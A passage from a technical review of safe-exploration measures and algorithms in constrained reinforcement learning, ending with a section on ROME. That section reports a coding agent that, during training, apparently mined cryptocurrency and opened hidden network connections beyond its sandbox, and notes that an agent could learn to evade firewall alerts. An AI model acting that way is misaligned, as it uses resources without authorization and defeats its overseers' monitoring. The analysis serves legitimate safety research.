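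P3O's settings may explain this. Its penalty weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time, so it needs 49 increases to reach 1. Until then, cost hardly affects the agent, so it can learn quickly.

PPO-PID had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. Their mean efficiencies are close, so the control terms reduced overshoot without slowing learning much on average, as Stooke and colleagues had intended.

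Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit, shows most clearly what a test of the finished policy misses:

| Method | Final return | Final episode cost | Exceeded the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

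All four algorithms produced safe final policies. Only FOCOPS, the 2020 algorithm that avoids two of CPO's approximations, stayed within the limit throughout training, but it barely learned to run.

### Exploratory actions or test episodes

A measure of harm during training should count the costs of the agent's own exploratory actions. The CRAX paper is inconsistent about whether cumulative violation does this. The appendix that defines the measure calls *C*(*t*) the "evaluated" cost, which suggests separate test episodes like the 128 that Tomilin and colleagues used for final scores. But the same appendix says the measure comes from the training curves, and another says reported costs are sums from the training rollouts, logged every million steps. Cumulative violation is therefore probably calculated from training rollouts.

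Scores from training and test episodes could differ widely. Suppose a policy steers a robot along the edge of a forbidden zone, and the random part of its actions pushes the robot inside for 40 steps per episode. Without that randomness, the robot might spend 20 steps inside during a test. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, the excess as a fraction of the limit is (40 − 25)/25 = 0.6 in training and zero in the test. Test scores would measure how safe each successive policy is when it stops exploring, and could understate the damage done during learning.

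Training rollouts have a smaller problem if each logged value is an average over a million steps, or about 1,000 episodes, because the average can hide excess cost in some of them. If 100 episodes have a cost of 125 each and the other 900 have a cost of 10, the average is 21.5 and the logged excess is zero. Scoring the two groups separately would give an excess of 0.4.

Overshoot also depends on the software. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a speed-limited ant in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, for two million steps with ten seeds. The agent finished with a return near 3,000 and a cost near 25 in both, but overshot less in CRAX. The two programs differ in how they simulate contact and how they convert the network's output to motor commands. Cumulative violations from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same algorithm on nominally the same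 task.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Fast simulation also let Tomilin and colleagues train every method with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level. They then calculated how precisely smaller numbers of runs would have fixed the final scores. Their measure is the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, the distance from the mean to either end of the range that should contain the true average, as a percentage of the mean:

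| Seeds | Half-width, average over tasks | Interval around a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 10 to 190 |
| 3 | 40% | 60 to 140 |
| 5 | 22% | 78 to 122 |

Using more than five seeds helps little on most tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width is about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On the hardest tasks it stays near 30% even with 20 seeds, because some runs fail to learn anything useful.

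Three seeds can also give false confidence. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs did not, which a researcher who stopped at three would not have seen.

Ray et al. and Eckel et al. used three seeds, and Zhao et al. used two for GUARD. The largest differences they found would probably hold with more seeds. For example, CPO's final violation in Safety Gym was more than 30 times TRPO-Lagrangian's, averaged over 18 tasks. Small differences on a single task, such as EMCC scores of 0.85 and 0.76, are much less certain. The seed study covers only final returns and costs, so it does not show how many runs are needed to estimate cumulative violation reliably.

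Running more seeds does not remove the effect of tuning. PPO-based methods limit how far each update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 in a separate test with three seeds, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on Point Push rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This moved all three from below FOCOPS, at 50, to above it. Their costs stayed close to the cost limit, so the setting affected the ranking by return far more than it affected safety.

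### Violation frequency and time to safety

Two runs with the same cumulative violation can differ in how often the agent exceeds the limit and how long each violation lasts. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, measure these separately. Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that applies only above the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\;g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

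Here *g* is the predicted excess over the limit, and ‖∇*g*‖ is how steeply *g* responds to changes in the network's weights. The division makes the correction larger where *g* responds weakly and smaller where it responds strongly. Each correction is intended to remove a fraction α of the excess, so with an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the intended reduction is 3 whether the response is weak or strong. An ordinary multiplier doesn't adjust for steepness and can overshoot where the response is steep.

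Belouadah and colleagues divide training into 500 rollouts of 20,000 steps. With $C_k$ as the average episode cost in rollout *k* and $J_k$ as the average return, they define:

- *Violation frequency* is the share of rollouts with $C_k>d$, counted only after the first 30% of training.
- *Time to safety* is *e* − *s* for a violation that begins at rollout *s* and ends when the cost is back within the limit at rollout *e*.
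- *Reward preservation* is $J_e/J_s$, the return after recovery divided by the return when the violation began.

The late start matters for safe exploration because it leaves out the first 150 rollouts, or three million steps, when an agent that began with random weights may do most of its damage. The run with a cost of 50 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards therefore has a violation frequency of zero. The window is better suited to showing whether an algorithm stays within the limit once it has had time to find it.

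Belouadah and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their "number of violations" must mean the number of rollouts above the limit, because 112 separate violations lasting seven rollouts each would not fit into a run of 500 rollouts. The shares below are that number divided by the 350 rollouts in the window. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an added penalty on the square of the excess.

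| Task | Algorithm | Share of rollouts above the limit | Time to safety (rollouts) | Reward preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | CSPO | 19% | 3.1 | 1.00 |
| PointGoal | APPO | 33% | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 32% | 7.1 | 1.00 |
| PointButton | CSPO | 30% | 3.7 | 0.96 |
| PointButton | APPO | 41% | 5.2 | 0.94 |
| PointButton | PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 5.1 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | CSPO | 12% | 8.2 | 1.00 |
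| HalfCheetah | APPO | 24% | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 31% | 26.3 | 1.01 |

CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks and APPO on the other three. CSPO had the fewest rollouts above the limit on five tasks. These results are good, but less uniform than the paper's claim that CSPO achieves low frequency and fast recovery across all tasks. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, CSPO was above the limit half as often as APPO but took more than twice as long to recover.

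Both measures ignore the size of the excess, so a cost of 26 counts as much as a cost of 260, and noise near the limit can affect the results. If a policy's true average cost is exactly at the limit of 25, its measured cost will be above 25 in about half of all rollouts by chance. If the rollouts are also independent, each stretch above the limit will last two rollouts on average. A time to safety of two or three can therefore occur without any recovery by the algorithm.

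Reward preservation fails for a different reason when returns are near zero or negative. If the return improves from −2 to −1 during recovery, the ratio of the new return to the old one is 0.5, which looks like a loss of half. If it worsens from −1 to −2, the ratio is 2. This affects the CarButton task, where several algorithms finished with negative returns.

### The share of episodes without any violation

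Under all of these measures, an average cost of up to 25 counts as safe. *SB-TRPO* reports *safety probability*, the share of episodes with no cost at all, for eleven algorithms. A companion measure, *safe reward*, is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. If ten episodes each return 20 and three contain a violation, the safety probability is 0.7 and the safe reward is 14.

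The algorithm itself changes CPO's rule for updates. Each update must achieve only a fixed share, 75% in the main tests, of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and it can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. The researchers set the cost limit to zero for all the other algorithms. These are results for Point Goal at Safety-Gymnasium's hardest level:

| Algorithm | Safety probability | Average episode cost | Return | Safe reward |
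|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 18 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| CPO | 0.86 | 9.3 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

All three would pass a test with a limit of 25, although between 14% and 32% of their episodes contained a violation. SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same average cost, at 18 and 17. TRPO-Lagrangian had violations in fewer episodes (21%, compared with 32% for SB-TRPO), but the average cost of those episodes was higher, at about 81 (17/0.21) compared with 56 (18/0.32).

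Safe reward has the same problem with negative numbers as reward preservation. An episode that returns −5 counts as zero if the robot also hits something, so the violation raises the score. This is why CPO's safe reward is higher than its ordinary return.

*SB-TRPO* measures safety probability over the last 50 training episodes. It explicitly leaves safe exploration out of scope because it assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Calculating safety probability over every episode from the start would give a strict measure of safety during training, and would require only the cost of each episode.

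### Underestimated cost as a cause of violations

These measures describe violations without explaining them. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues propose that violations persist because agents underestimate cost. Their argument starts from algorithms that estimate the future cost *Q* of each action and, while the agent is over the limit, assume that it will next choose the action with the lowest estimate. If the estimates contain random errors ε that average zero, the lowest one is too low on average:

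$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a}\big(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{a}Q(s,a)$$

For example, suppose several actions have the same true cost, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. With two actions, the lower estimate is too low three times in four, so its average error is −1. With five actions, the average error of the lowest estimate is almost −1.9. The error also spreads backward, because each state's estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. Dangerous actions with high rewards then look safe, and the agent keeps trying them.

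CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do not take this minimum when they estimate cost. Gao and colleagues argue that updating the policy toward low estimated cost has a similar effect in such methods, and they adapt a proof about overestimated rewards to support this. But the proof assumes that the estimate is already too low, on average, for the policy that an update with correct costs would produce. It shows that the error carries over to the actual new policy, but does not explain how the error arises.

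The direct evidence is a comparison of estimated and true costs for CPO and the Lagrangian method with control terms. The researchers measured the true costs by running each current policy for 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low across several tasks during training. This shows that the bias exists on those tasks, but not that it causes the violations. A network that initially predicts costs near zero would also underestimate them until it learned the costs of an agent that was already driving through hazards.

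Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, is closer to a test of the cause. The agent stores the unsafe states from its previous round of training and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c^{I}(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance to the *i*-th nearest stored state and ξ is 0.001. A stored state at distance zero contributes 1 to the sum, and one at distance 0.1 contributes 0.09. The algorithm rescales this extra cost and lowers its weight when the estimates become too high.

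On eight tasks, with six seeds and ten million steps, MICE reduced violations during training, and its cost estimates moved toward the true values. Its return was usually close to or above that of the other methods. On the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed within the limit of 25 throughout training.

An extra cost near danger would make an agent more cautious even if its original estimates were correct. The paper's worst-case bound for MICE is CPO's bound with the total extra cost subtracted from the limit, which amounts to a stricter limit. To address this objection, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so higher estimates alone did not produce the benefit. But a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it does little to distinguish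 them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that remembering unsafe states helps than that underestimation causes violations. A comparison with CPO at a lower cost limit, chosen to give the same return as MICE, would help to separate these two explanations.

### Two invented runs under each measure

Run A is the run from the earlier example, whose average episode cost is 50 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards. It has 100 rollouts of ten episodes, each 1,000 steps long. Every episode's cost equals the average for its phase, and no two unsafe steps are consecutive.

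Run B repeats a cycle of ten rollouts. The average episode cost is 30 in the first two and 10 in the other eight. All the cost in each rollout comes from one episode with a single unbroken violation, which lasts 300 steps in the first two rollouts and 100 in the others. The return is 20 in the first two rollouts and 18 in the others. Run A's return at the end of training is also 18.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Better run |
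|---|---|---|---|
| Final average episode cost | 20 | 10 | B |
| Cost rate | 0.026 | 0.014 | B |
| Cumulative violation | 0.2 | 0.04 | B |
| Violation frequency after 30% of training | 0% | 20% | A |
| Time to safety after 30% of training | No violations | 2 rollouts | A |
| Reward preservation after 30% of training | No violations | 0.9 | No comparison |
| Safety probability, last 50 episodes | 0% | 90% | B |
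| Safe reward, last 50 episodes | 0 | 16.2 | B |
| EMCC, late in training | 0.001 | 0.30 | A |

Run B has the lower total cost, with 14,000 unsafe steps to run A's 26,000, but run A is better on EMCC because its unsafe steps are scattered.

The conclusion about recovery depends on the window of rollouts measured. When counting starts at the first rollout, run A takes 20 rollouts to reach safety, ten times as long as run B. Over that window, both runs exceed the limit in 20% of their rollouts, so violation frequency no longer distinguishes them.

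## 2024 to 2026: Training from a known safe policy, and training language-model agents without one

Measures such as cumulative violation can only tally the harm from a training run after it has happened. Several recent methods try to prevent harm by giving the agent more knowledge at the start. No method can guarantee zero violations without outside knowledge, as the example of the two untried doors showed. That knowledge can be a policy, a set of places or a single action that the designer already knows to be safe.

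### ActSafe and a growing set of safe policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start with a set of policies that meet the cost limit, which the designer might get from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. The agent learns a model of its environment that predicts the next state and estimates its own uncertainty. Many versions of the environment fit the data at any time, and the agent judges each policy by the version in which that policy costs the most. If *P*(π′) is this worst-case cost for a safe policy π′, a new policy π joins the safe set when

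$$P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

*D* is an upper bound on how much more π could cost than π′, given how far their actions differ. With a limit of 25, a worst-case cost of 15 and a *D* of 12, the sum is 27, so the new policy can't be added. If more data lowers the worst-case cost to 12, the sum falls to 24 and the policy can be added.

In the first stage of training, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs the safe policies whose outcomes it is least sure about, because their data enlarges the set of policies it can certify as safe the most. In the second stage, it looks for the policy with the highest return in that set. An agent that pursued reward from the beginning might never collect the data needed to certify the best policy.

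As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in training meets the limit. However, their formula for *D* is very cautious. For example, keeping *D* below 10 allows the actions of the two policies to differ by only about one millionth when episodes last 1,000 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next state changes as much as the action does. For larger tasks, including control from camera images, As and colleagues use a practical version with neural networks and report significantly fewer violations than other methods, which is a weaker claim than reporting no violations.

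### Falling back on the prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which shares three authors with ActSafe, removes ActSafe's first stage, in which the agent ignores reward, because the agent can perform arbitrarily badly until that stage ends. Its algorithm, SOOPER, needs a single *safe prior policy*, which must meet the cost limit in every version of the environment that the designer considers possible but need not earn much reward.

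At each step the agent's own policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the agent checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau\;+\;\gamma^{t}\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode. $\bar Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. It includes a penalty for every step on which the model is uncertain. If the inequality holds, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

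Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12, and later costs count in full. If an action's estimated remaining cost is 10, the total is 22 and the agent may take it. If the estimate is 15, the total is 27, which is over the limit, so the prior takes over. The prior plays the same role as the 2008 backup policy of Hans and colleagues and the emergency stop in MASE, but it keeps working on the task instead of stopping.

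The agent improves its own policy in episodes simulated with the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior would take over in reality, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior would earn from that point. If the prior would earn 8 and the agent can find a safe way to earn 12, the agent learns to avoid the handover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. The agent called on the prior less and less often during training.

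### What the guarantee covers

The researchers prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the expected cost of every training episode stays within the limit. They also prove that the total return lost in learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume normally distributed disturbances, known bounds on how abruptly the environment, rewards and costs can change, and reliable uncertainty estimates. The tested version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates may not be reliable enough for the proofs to apply.

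The guarantee covers only expected cost, and the researchers leave limits on particular states to future work.

The safety theorem also seems to have a gap when outcomes are partly random. The rule counts costs that have occurred, but not risks the agent took without an accident. Suppose the agent already has an accurate model, the limit is 25, and a shortcut has a 10% chance of an accident that costs 200. The expected cost of the shortcut is 20, so the agent may take it. If nothing happens, its recorded cost is still zero and it may take the shortcut again. Over up to ten attempts, the probability of an accident is 65% and the expected cost is about 130, even if the prior policy would never have had an accident. Moldovan and Abbeel avoided this problem by defining safety for whole policies rather than single actions. A rule that also deducted the risks already taken from the limit would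 avoid it here.

### Five simulated tasks and a race car

No such failure appeared in the experiments. The researchers trained prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment, for example in friction, motor strength or the length of a pole. They then continued training in the test environment on five tasks, with five seeds each. They estimated each policy's average cost from 128 episodes and reported the highest average during training. This maximum takes every policy along the way into account, so it measures safe exploration as Xu and colleagues define it.

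SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and its return matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that stayed within it. All the algorithms started from the same prior, and they included a Lagrangian method and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that intervenes with a backup policy. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1.

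The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The cost depended on the car's kinetic energy at the moment of contact, so a fast crash counted for more than a light touch. A count of unsafe steps would not capture that difference. Starting from a prior trained in a simulator, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five repetitions and ended with about twice the prior's return. In a second experiment, they used a prior learned from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

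A further test shows that the prior reduces the amount of exploration needed as well as the number of accidents. The researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. An agent that used the prior only as a fallback and learned its own policy from scratch did not finish learning within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

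As with CRABS, the violation count starts only once the prior exists. For one navigation task, the prior came from two million recorded steps, and the count excludes any violations in those recordings.

### Certified ground on Mars

Prior knowledge can also be a set of safe places. Turchetta and colleagues' rover started from such a set and used a Gaussian process to judge the ground around it. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has. The paper's algorithm, Colsafe-MDP, otherwise needs the same prior knowledge as Turchetta and colleagues'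 method and still certifies only states from which the rover can return.

Murali and colleagues compared it with SNO-MDP, the Gaussian-process method that MASE had also competed against, on a map of Mars with a slope limit of 29°:

| | Colsafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for safe exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

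The saving in time is expected from the design. The number of certified states is hard to interpret. Murali and colleagues describe the map as a 40-by-40 grid with a sixth of its squares unsafe, which leaves about 1,330 safe squares. That is fewer than the 1,979 states in the table, and they do not explain the difference. They also ran a version of SNO-MDP that stops enlarging its safe area early if the best route already leads back inside it, so a smaller area is partly intended.

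The single violation is weak evidence too. Both methods allow a small probability of failure, and the table gives one result per method. Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to reproduce its earlier results, so tuning may also have contributed.

The estimate that takes less computation is also less precise. With the settings used on Mars, its error margin never falls below 0.08, however often the rover measures, so the rover cannot certify ground it estimates to be steeper than about 25°, although the limit is 29°.

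### A method that allows violations

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start without a safe policy and accept some violations. Their algorithm, KBSE, learns a function *B* that is at most η in the starting state and at least ν in every unsafe state, and that rises by at most *c* per step on average. The probability of entering an unsafe state within *T* steps is then at most

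$$\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}$$

With η = 0.1, *c* = 0.0002, *T* = 1,000 and ν = 1, the bound is 0.3. Luo and Ma's barrier certificate would allow no crossing, but on some systems no policy can guarantee that. When KBSE predicts that an action will lead to an unsafe state, it substitutes the closest action it predicts to be safe.

Majumdar and colleagues count the violations during training and also give a lower bound on the finished policy's probability of staying safe:

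| Task | Violations in training | Point in training by which 90% had occurred | Lower bound on probability of staying safe | Average cost of finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 0.572 | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 53% | 0.729 | 0 |
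| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 0.872 | 0 |

The four-legged ant is the clearest case of unsafe training producing a safe policy. KBSE's finished policy had no cost in the tests, while those of the four comparison algorithms had average costs between 50 and 412. A benchmark that tested only finished policies would rank KBSE first on this task and leave out the more than 100,000 violations during training.

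Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations decrease significantly in the later stages of training, which is true of the inverted pendulum, the walker and the humanoid. At a constant rate, 90% of violations would occur in the first 90% of training, so figures of 82% for the pendulum and the mountain car show little improvement.

The paper does not report how many violations the comparison algorithms committed during training, because it says their formulation does not permit violations. But anyone can count how often an agent enters an unsafe state, whatever its algorithm assumes, as GUARD's cost rates show. Without those counts, readers cannot tell from the results whether KBSE trained more safely than the other algorithms.

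### The price of caution

A safe starting point can also keep an agent from learning. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan simulated air missions. Each episode is one decision, in which the agent proposes a plan and a simulator carries it out. The mission counts as a violation if it loses a crewed aircraft, leaves one with too little fuel or sends one into closed airspace. The agent can always stand down, which is safe but earns little reward. The target was a violation rate of at most 5% in each of five scenarios.

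Their own algorithm, HardNet-PPO, starts with standing down as its only approved plan. It trains five networks to predict risk and approves a plan if even the most pessimistic prediction is at most 5%. To find out more, it may try unapproved plans, but only while

$$v<0.05\,(n+1)$$

where *n* is the number of training missions so far in that scenario and *v* the number of violations. One violation at the start therefore rules out further experiments for about 20 missions.

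This ration worked as intended. HardNet-PPO had between 317 and 332 violations in 8,000 training missions, depending on the seed. The other constrained algorithms had at least 533, and plain PPO had between 2,760 and 4,332. In most scenarios HardNet-PPO also learned useful plans. In one of them, though, the result depended on the seed:

| Seed | Missions in which the aircraft went ahead, out of 1,200 | Violations among them | Plan learned | Reward |
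|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 55 | Stand down | 0.336 |
| 1 | 301 | 46 | A safe and effective plan | 0.716 |
| 2 | 64 | 54 | Stand down | 0.336 |

The ration allows about 60 violations in 1,200 missions. In seeds 0 and 2, nearly every attempt failed, so the agent could make only about 60 attempts. In seed 1, the agent happened to try better plans early and only 15% of its attempts failed, so it gained five times as much experience from a similar number of violations.

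Bagci and colleagues explain that an agent needs 59 trials in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan violates at most 5% of the time, since a plan with a true rate of 5% would pass that test with a probability of $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. Seeds 0 and 2 had three and ten clean attempts in total, which is too few. Plain PPO found a plan without test violations in two of three seeds, but only after a period when about two thirds of its training missions in that scenario had violations.

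An agent that always stands down commits no safety violations, but its record alone is not enough to tell whether no safe plan exists or the agent failed to find one. Bagci and colleagues therefore report how often the aircraft went ahead and what the mission achieved, alongside the violations. They suggest directing exploration toward plans whose risk is uncertain, much as ActSafe does in its first stage. With three seeds, they could not establish how often the problem occurs.

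### Learning a safe policy first

If nobody can supply a safe policy, an agent can find one by committing a limited number of violations. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this approach in problems with finitely many states and actions and several kinds of reward. Its basic algorithm, like DOPE, needs to be given a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs, and it provides the same guarantee. If the designer knows the policy but not its costs, the agent can estimate the costs cautiously and still avoid violations.

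If neither is known, the agent first learns a safe policy and an upper estimate of its costs in an estimation phase. The total violation stays below a constant however long training continues, but that constant can still be too large for a machine that one accident would destroy. The theory also assumes that a strictly safe policy exists and that the agent receives a cost signal for everything the designer wants to limit.

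### ROME

That last assumption failed in the training of ROME, a language model that acts as a coding agent. Reinforcement learning for such an agent starts from a trained model, which is already a policy. But that model can serve as a safe prior only if someone has shown that it meets a stated safety requirement.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that presents ROME, describes a training system in which the agent works in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate its actions. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, research teams within Alibaba's AI efforts developed the 30-billion-parameter model for multi-step coding tasks. During reinforcement learning, it tried to mine cryptocurrency and to open hidden network connections without being told to do either.

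The team learned of this from outside the training process, when a firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (March 2026) adds that ROME was then stopped.

The team concluded that the behavior was a side effect of reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stresses that this does not mean the agent made a conscious decision, and describes the mining as a route to a higher reward. That explanation is incomplete, because it is not clear how mining would raise the score on a coding task.

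It is also not certain that the agent was the source. A firewall alert shows that traffic left a server, but not which program sent it or why. A coding agent may install and run other people's software, which can contain a hidden mining program. According to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the team ruled out planted instructions and any other manipulation. The strongest evidence for that conclusion would be a close match between the times of the alerts and the times of commands that the agent itself had written.

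Whichever was the cause, none of the standard measures of safe exploration would have recorded the incident. No cost signal covered unauthorized use of the servers, so each step of it had a cost of zero. The episode cost, cost rate, EMCC and cumulative violation would therefore all have been zero, and a Lagrangian method would have had nothing to penalize. The designers could turn firewall alerts into a cost, but that would cover only what the firewall recognizes, and the agent might learn to avoid triggering alerts without stopping the behavior.

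The race car fits Ray and colleagues' 2019 forecast that training would move into the real world. Its designers chose to train on the real machine after giving it a cost function and a safe prior policy. ROME's training was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but it also reached the real world because the sandbox ran on real servers with computing power and an internet connection. Gronauer's argument that failures in a simulator harm nobody holds only as long as the agent's actions have no effect outside the simulator.
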